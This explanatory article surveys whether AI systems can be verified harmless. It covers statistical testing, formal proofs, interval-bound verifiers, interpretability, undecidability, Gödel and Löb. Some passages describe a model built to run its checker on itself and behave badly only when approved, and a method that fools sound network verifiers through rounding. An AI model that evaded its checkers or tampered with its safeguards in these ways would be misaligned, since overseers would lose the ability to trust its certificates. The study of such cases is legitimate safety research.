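# Can an AI be verified to do no harm? Proof, outside checks and interpretability

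## What would it mean to verify that an AI will do no harm?

Verification, in computing, means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement. For most of the history of software, the system was a program that somebody wrote line by line, and the requirement was something like "the total on the invoice equals the sum of its lines". Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots and software agents, instead acquire their behaviour in training, and the requirement people most want them to meet, that they do no harm, has no agreed exact wording. People disagree about how much anyone can establish under those conditions, and their arguments draw on logic, statistics and the study of the networks' inner workings.

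A learned system is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than by a programmer. The usual kind is a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and sends the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training starts with random weights, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The code for this arithmetic is short, and it is the same whether the weights make the network translate French or write malware, so reading it reveals the network's shape but almost nothing about what the network does.

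The weights can be inspected too, but they are a very long list of numbers with nothing to explain what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Those mechanisms can be strange even for easy tasks. One of the paper's examples is a small network that learned modular addition (adding hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). Instead of the ordinary addition a person would use, the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

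### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a bank's chatbot must never reveal one customer's address to another. Testers send it 1,000 requests, and it leaks no addresses. They can truthfully claim that it passed these tests, but that claim covers only those 1,000 requests.

To claim that the AI fails less often than some rate p on this kind of input, the testers must also draw the 1,000 requests independently and at random from the stream of requests the bank expects. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p reaches 0.3%. So the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.3%. A bank with a million such requests a day could still leak nearly 3,000 addresses daily within that limit, and the guarantee no longer holds if the stream changes, for instance because an attacker has started writing the requests.

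Verifying that the chatbot never does this on any input is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^47 possible messages of just ten pieces, which is too many to test.

Readers can easily mistake published safety figures for a stronger kind of claim than they are. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, notes that this figure comes from an internal set of test prompts and does not bound the model's behaviour outside that set.

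### What a proof looks like

Sorting is the classic case where a claim about every input can be proved. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, works through a program a few lines long. To sort a list, the program sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first item where it belongs. In a test of one input, it sorts 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 into 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9.

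A proof requires a written definition of "correct". The chapter requires a sorting program to return, for every list, an output that is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, with nothing lost or added. The second condition is needed because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first.

The proof then follows the program's steps. Inserting an item into an ordered list leaves it ordered, because the program puts the new item just before the first one that is at least as large. An empty list is already in order. If the program correctly sorts every list of some length, it also sorts every list one item longer, because it sorts all but one item and then inserts the remaining one. It therefore sorts lists of every length. A similar argument shows that the output is a rearrangement of the input. A page of reasoning can cover infinitely many cases here because the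 proof can rely on what each step of the program does. Nobody knows in advance which parts of a trained network a proof could rely on in this way, or whether there are any.

TimSort, a more realistic sorting program, shows how much a proof can add to testing. It was written in 2002 and is the default in Python, Java and Android, so it runs on billions of devices. In 2013 a group including de Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, tried to prove it correct and could not, because it had a bug. TimSort divides its input into stretches that are already in order and records their lengths in a small array. The array is big enough as long as each stretch is longer than the next two together, because the lengths then grow so fast that even a huge input produces only a few stretches. But the code enforced this rule only among the last three lengths, so the rule could be broken further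 back. The group built an input that used this bug to crash the program. Checking the last four lengths fixed it, and the proof of the fixed version took more than two million inference steps.

However, that proof, given in full in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2019), establishes that the repaired program always finishes and never throws an error, but not that the output is sorted, as *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) notes. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) found a further bug in the Java implementation that could still make a sort fail midway. A proof applies to one version of a program and one statement of what the program should do. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, another edition of the textbook chapter, warns students that the computer can confirm that a program matches the statement, but that they are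 responsible for getting the statement right.

### The vocabulary, on a very small network

A small experiment in Agarwal's preprint illustrates most of the terms used in the debate. The network takes two numbers, has 32 units in its middle layer and returns one number. Agarwal trained it to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1, that is, at every point in a small square.

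That requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It is also a semantic property, meaning that it concerns what the network computes rather than how it is built, such as whether it has 32 middle units. A verifier is any procedure that takes a system and a specification and returns a verdict. Agarwal's verifier was interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of each input and calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer, through to the output. If the lower bound on the output is 0.5 or more, the verifier issues a certificate.

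A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that breaks the specification. Interval bound propagation is sound because the true output can never fall below the computed bound. A verifier that rejects everything is also sound, so soundness alone is not very useful. A verifier is complete if it certifies every system that meets the specification. Interval bound propagation is not complete because it treats each unit as though it could reach its worst value independently of the others, which usually makes the computed range wider than the real one. In the experiment, the verifier certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square. For boxes covering 64% or more, it returned "inconclusive", and its lower bound for the whole square was 0.0002.

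Agarwal interprets this as a failure of completeness in practice. That may be so, but the network had reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of points, so it might break the rule somewhere in the full square. If it does, withholding the certificate was right. A loose bound is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Accepting loose bounds makes the check faster. Interval bounds need roughly one pass through the network, so computing them is tractable, meaning that the running time grows only polynomially with the system's size. A naive exact check has to cover every combination of the 32 units, each of which is either switched off or passing its signal on. That makes 2^32 combinations, about 4.3 billion, and every further unit doubles the number.

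Verification also depends on how much access the verifier has to the model. Someone with black-box access can only supply inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, which are needed to compute the interval bounds.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop running on a given input. Rice's theorem extends this result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but the answer for a particular program may still be easy to find, as it was for insertion sort.

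### Two research traditions

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves programs correct against specifications. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) writes the usual specification for a neural network as g(x, net(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in a bounded region, where g is negative exactly when the output is undesirable. The verifier's task is to find a proof or a counterexample. Complete methods split the problem into cases until they find one, which takes more time. Incomplete methods compute bounds, as above, and may find neither, but they work on larger networks. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) reported that they could handle several hundred thousand weights, still far fewer than a language model has. As with TimSort, there is also a question of what exactly the proof covers,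 because verifiers typically reason about a network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed copy rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses that difference to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start without a specification and try to work out, from a network's weights and activity, which algorithm it carries out. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. In an early and much-cited example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model modest for its time, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which are components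 that move information between words. They claim that these heads form a circuit, the part of the network that produces the behaviour. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. To test this, they replaced the output of the attention heads outside the circuit with an average, left the network's other kinds of component alone, and checked whether the model could still do the task.

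### Three things called incompleteness

"Incomplete" has three different meanings here. Gödel incompleteness applies to mathematical theories. Any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements unproved. An incomplete verifier rejects some systems that meet the specification. In interpretability research, an incomplete explanation leaves out part of what the network does. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as complete if it contains all the nodes that the model uses for the task, and report that theirs fails the hardest tests of this. They unexpectedly found backup heads that take over the copying only when the regular ones are knocked out. "Coverage" is a better word for this third sense, meaning the share of the computation that an explanation accounts for.

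None of the three implies another in any simple way. Interval bounds fail to certify some safe networks because the bounds are crude. For a network of 32 units, a slower verifier can settle the cases they leave open, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't affect whether it can. An explanation with poor coverage might still support a proof if someone can bound how much the unexplained remainder could change the output.

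Yet arguments about AI safety often slide between them, and the vocabulary encourages it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, defines "complete" for proof methods and for network verifiers within a few lines of each other. The first version of Agarwal's preprint even puts "every genuinely aligned system receives it" under the heading of soundness, though that is completeness. (An aligned system is one that reliably pursues the objectives people intended.)

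Some papers' conclusions depend on reading more into a theorem than it proves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states Gödel's theorem with its proper conditions, then concludes that a verifier working inside a theory that meets them must either miss some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. But the theorem only provides an unprovable sentence. Getting one about a program's safety takes a further construction, and even then the program may be nothing like one that anybody would build. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) cites Gödel to argue that a language model cannot fully explain itself, because a complex enough formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. Gödel didn't prove that, and a program can print out its own complete text. *The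 Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes furthest. It lists Rice's theorem, Gödel's theorem and a result from control theory as jointly demonstrating that universal verification of AI safety is impossible, even though the three results are about different things.

### What is in dispute

The most theoretical disagreement is over whether proof is possible at all. Gumbau Mezquita holds that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". Agarwal uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that three properties cannot all be achieved together, but stresses that any two of them can be. The answer depends largely on whether the question concerns one method for all possible systems or the single system someone is about to release.

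If certainty is out of reach, the remaining question is how much partial checks are worth, whether tests before release or monitors that inspect each output during use. The Scientific American opinion essay *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* argues that safety testing can at best give an illusion of safety. Agarwal considers bounded and statistical guarantees viable and essential in practice, provided that whoever makes a safety claim states which inputs it covers and what error rate it allows.

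It is disputed whether looking inside a model would help to verify it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" but believes that interpretability has a real chance of producing something like a precise MRI scan for models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts this because models are so large. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, the model could presumably have been far smaller. This is a strong argument against the possibility of a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against explaining a single dangerous behaviour, which is closer to what a safety specification would require.

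## Do undecidability theorems rule out a proof of harmlessness?

The case against proof starts with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no algorithm can do this in every case.

### Why nobody can write a perfect halting checker

The proof relies on the fact that programs are text, so a program can take another program, or even itself, as input. A word counter, for instance, can count the words in its own source code.

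Now suppose that somebody has written a program called Halts. Given the text of any program P and any input, it works for a finite time and then prints "yes" if P stops on that input and "no" if P runs forever. Anyone who has Halts can write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and follows these steps:

1. Use Halts to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
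2. If the answer is "yes", go into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "no", stop.

When Contrary runs on its own text, Halts is wrong whichever answer it gives. If Halts outputs "yes", Contrary loops forever, and if Halts outputs "no", Contrary stops. Halts was supposed to be right every time, so it cannot exist.

The argument holds however Halts works, so a cleverer method would not help. However, the program that defeats Halts is peculiar because somebody built it from Halts to do the opposite of whatever Halts predicts. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction against a checker of AI systems. It describes a model that runs the checker on the model's own code, gives a bad output on at least one input if the checker approves it, and behaves well if the checker rejects it.

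The hard part of the halting problem is confirming that a program never stops. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show that, but one that has run for a year without stopping may still stop tomorrow. Safety claims are usually hard to confirm for the same reason, since they are claims that something never happens.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published Rice's theorem in 1953. Its proof shows how to turn a perfect checker for any property the theorem covers into a perfect checker for halting.

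Suppose a perfect checker could determine, for every bank chatbot, whether it would ever reveal a customer's address. Someone who wants to know whether a program T stops on an input I could then write a chatbot that responds to every message by silently running T on I and then printing a customer's address. This chatbot leaks the address exactly when T stops, because it never reaches the printing step if T runs forever. They could therefore find out whether T stops by giving the chatbot's code to the checker, without running the chatbot. No algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so a perfect leak checker cannot exist.

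The general proof, which Gumbau Mezquita reproduces, replaces the leak with any behaviour q that has the property when a program that never outputs anything lacks it, or the reverse. The combined program runs T on I and then does q, so it behaves exactly like q if T stops and like the silent program if T doesn't. A semantic property depends only on behaviour, so the checker has to give different verdicts in the two cases, which reveals whether T stops.

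This construction fails if every program has the property, because then there is no q to use. It also fails for questions about how a program is written, such as whether its text is shorter than 100 lines, which is easy to decide by counting.

### The same argument applied to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI systems far more intelligent than people. They define a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I in isolation from the outside world, then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people in a finite time. T cannot hurt anybody while it is isolated, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists.

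This proof is correct, and a slightly stronger result follows from it. Any verifier that never certifies a harmful program must leave some harmless programs uncertified, however long it runs. Suppose a verifier could certify every harmless program and no harmful one, though it might run forever on the harmful ones. We could then find out whether T stops on I by running the verifier on HaltHarm and T on I at the same time. If T stops, we will see it stop. If T never stops, HaltHarm is harmless and the verifier will eventually certify it. One of these must happen, so we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

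But it is still easy to write a sound verifier in this setting. Suppose that HarmHumans is the only operation in the programming language that can hurt anyone. A verifier could search a program's text for HarmHumans, certify the program if the word is absent, and return "don't know" otherwise. It always finishes and never certifies a harmful program. It does fail to certify HaltHarm when T runs forever, even though HaltHarm is harmless in that case.

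Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when they decide whether a machine is harmful. That follows only if the verifier must always answer "harmful" or "harmless". If it can also answer "don't know", it can avoid false certificates entirely, but it will fail to certify some harmless systems. How much that matters depends on whether anybody wanted to use those systems. Failing to certify HaltHarm is no loss. The verifier would be useless if it couldn't certify any capable language model, but undecidability gives no reason to expect that.

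### From every program to one program

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some programs remain predictable. To apply a result about all programs to a single AI system, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program it receives. They add that its input is as complex as the state of the world. Predicting what this machine will do then amounts to predicting what every program will do.

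The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the result to one in mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but some statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is entirely predictable, and engineers routinely reason about much larger programs. As for the added assumption, CSER argues that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

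This reply's conclusion is right, but the distinction between all programs and one program doesn't fully answer the argument. Taken literally, the assumption allows a single machine R that runs any program in its input, including programs that call HarmHumans. No algorithm can predict for every input whether R will do harm, so undecidability can arise with one fixed system.

Verifying R, however, means determining whether it ever does harm. It does harm when given a one-line program that calls HarmHumans, so anyone can prove that R is unsafe. The harder and more realistic case is a system that could work through any program step by step but wouldn't carry out every action the program calls for. The assumption that a system can simulate any program doesn't settle whether such a system is safe, or whether anyone could prove that it is.

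A programmable pocket calculator illustrates what these theorems cover. If it had unlimited memory, it could run any program, so no algorithm could tell, for every program a user enters, whether the display will ever show a 7. But the calculator can easily be proved never to send an email, because it has no network connection. Every program it can run has this property, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

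Now suppose somebody wires the display to a furnace so that a 7 opens the gas valve. Whether the calculator is dangerous now depends on the program, and no method can judge all programs correctly. We can still judge some programs, such as one that only ever displays 0. Language models are more like the calculator with the furnace because people and other software act on the text they produce, so proving that a model can only output text would be easy but would establish very little about whether it is harmless.

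A real calculator also has limited memory, which removes the undecidability. With 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, its memory can be in 2^8000 states, about 10^2408. If a program runs for more steps than that without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A checker could therefore settle any case by counting steps. The same is true of every physical computer, though the count would take too long to finish in practice.

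Melo and colleagues think the theorem still matters in practice for finite machines, because establishing a property of one computer would take a much larger computer, and checking that one would take an even larger one. That fairly describes exhaustive search, but a proof can use a program's structure instead. For example, the proof that insertion sort works covers lists too long for any computer to store.

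Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence, they say, would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express any algorithm, and would have powerful sensors and take the whole state of the world as its input. They think it would need all of this to address problems like epidemics and climate change.

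Proving that an AI is harmless in the open world is difficult, mainly because somebody has to write down what counts as harm there. Using a Turing-complete programming language does not rule out a proof. Java is Turing-complete, and researchers still proved that the repaired version of its TimSort always finishes without an error. A proof needs the particular program to have a structure it can use, and a trained network may not have one.

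Their paper also uses busy beavers to show how hard individual cases can be. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five states, and all attempts to show that about 40 five-state machines never stop had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, confirming that the longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

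A case that looked hopeless was eventually proved, but the proof took decades of work on machines far simpler than any AI system. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the problem can be solved for any given number of states, but that the method must become more complex without limit as the number grows. This describes what undecidability means in practice better than the word "impossible" does. It is still a reason for pessimism about AI, since busy beavers are hard to analyse partly because nobody designed them to be understood, and the same is true of a trained network's weights.

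### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but emphasize the word "arbitrary". Because nobody can check an arbitrary AI, they argue, developers should build systems whose design guarantees the property they want. They propose starting from a finite set of components with proofs and combining them only through operations that preserve what was proved. This yields infinitely many systems, each with a proof.

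Melo and colleagues use stopping as their main example. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic in each of a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. If its input is also a fixed L bits long, there are only 2^L possible inputs. Given a judge program that marks each output as acceptable or not, a checker could test every input. Whether the network meets the specification is then decidable, although Melo and colleagues concede that the check would take too long to be practical.

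The paper's title attributes this result to halting, but the fixed input length is just as important. A program can take a number n, run T on I for n steps, do harm if T has stopped by then, and otherwise do nothing. This program stops on every input. But it does harm for some n if and only if T stops on I, so no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program of this kind, whether it is safe. Melo and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that guaranteed halting alone makes other properties decidable.

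Language models satisfy both conditions for a single response, because they accept a limited amount of text and developers cap the length of the reply. The undecidability theorems therefore don't apply, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

Building a system from proved parts works well for some properties. If two components always stop, running one after the other will always stop too. Melo and colleagues also give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might output a number above 1, which isn't a valid probability, but adding a final step that forces every output into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees that it won't.

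It is much less clear that harmlessness can be built up in this way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a position paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites evidence that individually safe answers can reveal harmful information when combined. If so, joining two harmless components might not produce a harmless whole. Melo and colleagues have not shown which operations would preserve harmlessness in a language model, and they describe applying their method to such models as future work. They also stress that making a property decidable does not make a system aligned.

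Melo and colleagues point out a further problem with software agents. An agent usually runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the model signals that the task is finished. Each call to the model stops, but the loop may not, because the model might never give that signal. The guarantee is then lost, even though the model is unchanged. The judge was defined for one response at a time, and the loop may never produce a final output for it to examine. Melo and colleagues say some reasoning systems make this worse by design, because they suppress the model's signal that it has finished thinking and append the word "Wait" to make it continue.

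One of their remedies is a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. This restores the guarantee that the agent stops, provided that the software it calls also stops. But it makes exhaustive checking even less practical. If the agent takes 100 steps and receives L bits of new information at each, there are 2^(100L) possible histories rather than 2^L.

Another remedy is to give the system an objective of the form U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time t. After some time T the penalty exceeds every possible reward, so continuing is never worthwhile. Melo and colleagues treat this as a mathematical guarantee that the system eventually halts. This guarantee is weaker than the counter's because it holds only if the trained system actually pursues U, which is the sort of thing verification was meant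 to establish. A counter in the surrounding software works whatever objective the model pursues, as long as the model can't alter the counter.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the finite world

Gumbau Mezquita replied to Melo and colleagues in June 2026, arguing that undecidability returns even when everything is finite. The reply depends on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them, such as railway stations and the direct trains between them. A logical sentence, such as "every station has a direct train to some other station", can be true in some structures and false in others. We can check whether this sentence is true of one network by going through its stations. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

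The proof uses the halting problem again. A table can record the run of a program T, with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. A logical sentence can describe a complete run by stating that the first row contains the input, each later row follows from the one before by T's rules, and T has stopped in some row. A finite table that fits this description exists exactly when T stops, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when T runs forever. An algorithm that listed every sentence that is true in all finite structures would eventually list this negation if T never stops. Running the algorithm alongside T would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

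Gumbau Mezquita interprets each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. On this view, Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty elsewhere.

The theorem is sound, but the reply doesn't contradict what Melo and colleagues claim about a network with a fixed design and a fixed input length. Gumbau Mezquita's own corollary shows that safety is decidable for any specific finite structure by exhaustive search. Certification is impossible only when the certificate has to cover structures of every size. A company that releases one model on known hardware doesn't need such a certificate. Even if it wanted to cover every configuration up to some maximum size, there would be finitely many to check.

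Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single algorithm that handles every specification. It leaves open whether somebody can prove a particular specification for structures of every size, as the proof of insertion sort does for lists. The result therefore still depends on the system being arbitrary, and now also on the specification being arbitrary.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a universal certificate is needed because a system that can rewrite itself might turn into any configuration next. This argument is about change over time and needs separate support. It doesn't make a fixed system any harder to verify.

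The preprint combines this result with one about computational difficulty. Even for a fixed finite environment, some specifications are so complex that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can check them all. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable together, and uses chess as an illustration. Chess has about 10^44 positions, so exhaustive search would find a perfect strategy, but nobody can complete the search. According to the preprint, the difficulty result concerns worst-case specifications, and others may be easy to check. Here too, completeness is the requirement that makes verification hard. Interval bound propagation is not complete, but it is both sound and fast. Gumbau Mezquita treats it as an empirical question whether a particular deployed system ever falls into the gap that the theorems describe.

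### Stronger claims built on these theorems

Several authors have used undecidability to support much broader conclusions about AI. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Turing's and Gödel's results to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. This doesn't follow, because even when no method can predict every program in a class, some of those programs can be predictable, such as one that prints one line and stops.

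*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys more than 40 results that appear to limit what AI, or the people who control it, can achieve, and groups them by mechanism. Rice's theorem and the impossibility of containment belong under deduction, which covers attempts to reach complete certainty by reasoning. The other groups are induction (learning from limited data), indistinguishability (telling apart systems that produce the same observations), trade-offs (goals that conflict), and intractability (computations that need too much time or memory).

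Sorting the results is useful because different groups call for different responses. More computing power can help with a long calculation, for instance, but it won't reconcile conflicting goals. The evidence is also uneven. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark some entries as unproved and others as less than rigorous, including the claim that AI is uncontrollable, which they list as shown only "under degenerate conditions". They warn that some theorems depend on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

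They conclude that the deductive results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". Rice's theorem supports this if it means that no single method can give a guarantee for every safe system. The theorem doesn't support the stronger reading, that no system can ever have a guarantee. A program with a correctness proof is a counterexample to that reading, at least for the specification the proof covers.

Großmann's position paper makes the boldest claim, that alignment is not solvable even when somebody has specified a concrete target. But in the body of the paper, Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and notes that the theorems are worst-case results that don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The remaining claim is that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment "across open-ended deployment conditions". Much of the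 support for it comes from outside computability theory. For example, training relies on imperfect measures of what people want, and rare failures add up when a system runs millions of times.

Großmann defends the use of worst-case theorems by arguing that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. This is true of inputs, since a guarantee that a chatbot never leaks an address must cover the strangest message anybody could send it. But Rice's theorem is about the worst-case program, and a verifier for that chatbot doesn't have to handle HaltHarm or a model built specifically to contradict the verifier. Developers can choose which system to release, and they could choose one they know how to verify, if they can find one that is also worth using.

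## What do Gödel's theorems add, and who can vouch for the checker?

Developers who have found a system they know how to verify still need a theory in which to carry out the proof. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe adding and multiplying whole numbers. They also allow proof by induction, the method that let the insertion sort proof cover lists of every length. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that theories like PA cannot settle some questions, including whether they are free of contradiction. A safety certificate depends on the theory and the checker behind it, so developers need to know how much this gap matters.

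### The two theorems and their conditions

Both theorems apply to any theory F that contains enough arithmetic (PA has enough), has proofs a computer can check, and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first theorem is that there is a statement in F's language that F neither proves nor refutes. The second is that F does not prove its own consistency.

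Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers that F can express. He then built a sentence G that is equivalent, within F, to "G has no proof in F". If F proved G, a computer could check that proof, and F could reproduce the check and so prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true. If a consistent F refuted G, it would prove that G has a proof when none exists. Gödel needed a slightly stronger condition than consistency to rule this out, but J. Barkley Rosser later modified the sentence so that consistency was enough.

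The second theorem also gives a program that F cannot prove safe. The program, Search, goes through all possible texts in order, checks whether each is a proof in F that 0 = 1, and harms someone if it finds one. Search is harmless exactly when F is consistent, which F can't prove. This example supplies the step missing from Gumbau Mezquita's argument, but a stronger theory can prove Search harmless.

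Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI must contain PA and so falls under Gödel's theorem, whereas narrow systems can work with the real numbers. But an AI is a program, not a theory, and the specification determines which theory a proof about it requires. For example, whether Agarwal's 32-unit network returns at least 0.5 everywhere in a square is a question about real numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can settle every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order, so his method can in principle answer this question. Gödel's theorem would not prevent this even if the same network were part of a very general system.

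PA is a theory in first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects of some kind, such as "for every number", but not about all sets of those objects. In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also mistakenly claims that first-order logic "does not contain PA", so that designers must choose between a complete set of proof rules and an adequate account of arithmetic. Designers don't face this choice, because the rules of first-order logic are complete in the sense that they derive everything that follows from the axioms, even though PA is incomplete in the sense that its axioms leave some statements open.

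### Why an agent can't approve its own successor

To affirm that its proofs are reliable, a reasoner that works in F would have to prove "if F proves X, then X is true" for each statement X. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that it usually can't. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any theory at least as powerful as PA. If such a theory proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X.

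This follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves "if X is provable in F, then X" but doesn't prove X. Add "X is false" to F as a new axiom. The enlarged theory is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of X in F. The enlarged theory also proves that X has no proof in F, since such a proof would make X true, contradicting the new axiom. But "X has no proof in F" is equivalent to the consistency of the enlarged theory. The enlarged theory would therefore prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

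In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build or rewrite other AI systems. They studied tiling agents, which pass their important properties on to their successors. For example, an agent that runs a dam might open a valve only when it has a proof in F that this is safe. Before handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule, the agent must prove that every valve the successor opens is safe to open. The rule guarantees that the successor will have a proof each time, but the agent must also prove that, for every valve, if F proves that opening it is safe, then opening it is safe. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this for every valve only if it also proves that every valve is safe to open, including any that would flood the valley.

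Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the problem exists even before the agent changes itself, because it can't affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, but after enough generations there might be little reasoning power left. Weaver notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none drops below a chosen level of deductive power.

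The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it for standard logics of knowledge and belief, which assume that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs and believe that they have those beliefs. Such a logic becomes inconsistent once it can also express sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid this.

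However, the dam agent has trouble only because it tries to approve all the successor's decisions in advance. If the successor instead submits a proof for each valve, the agent can check that proof and conclude that the valve is safe, without needing the general claim that everything F proves is true. Checking each proof takes time, but it avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem entirely.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard raises a different doubt, arguing that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. An agent can prove facts of pure mathematics without observing anything, but a proof about a real valve depends on assumptions about the agent's sensors and memory, and the agent has to give those assumptions probabilities. Hibbard also notes that recent success in AI has come from statistical learning rather than logic. The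 Löbian obstacle, though a precise result, therefore applies to a kind of agent that developers mostly don't build.

### Trusting one's own probabilities

If an agent cannot be certain about its own reasoning, it might do better with probabilities. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this idea in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including unproved mathematical conjectures, and revises the probabilities as it computes longer.

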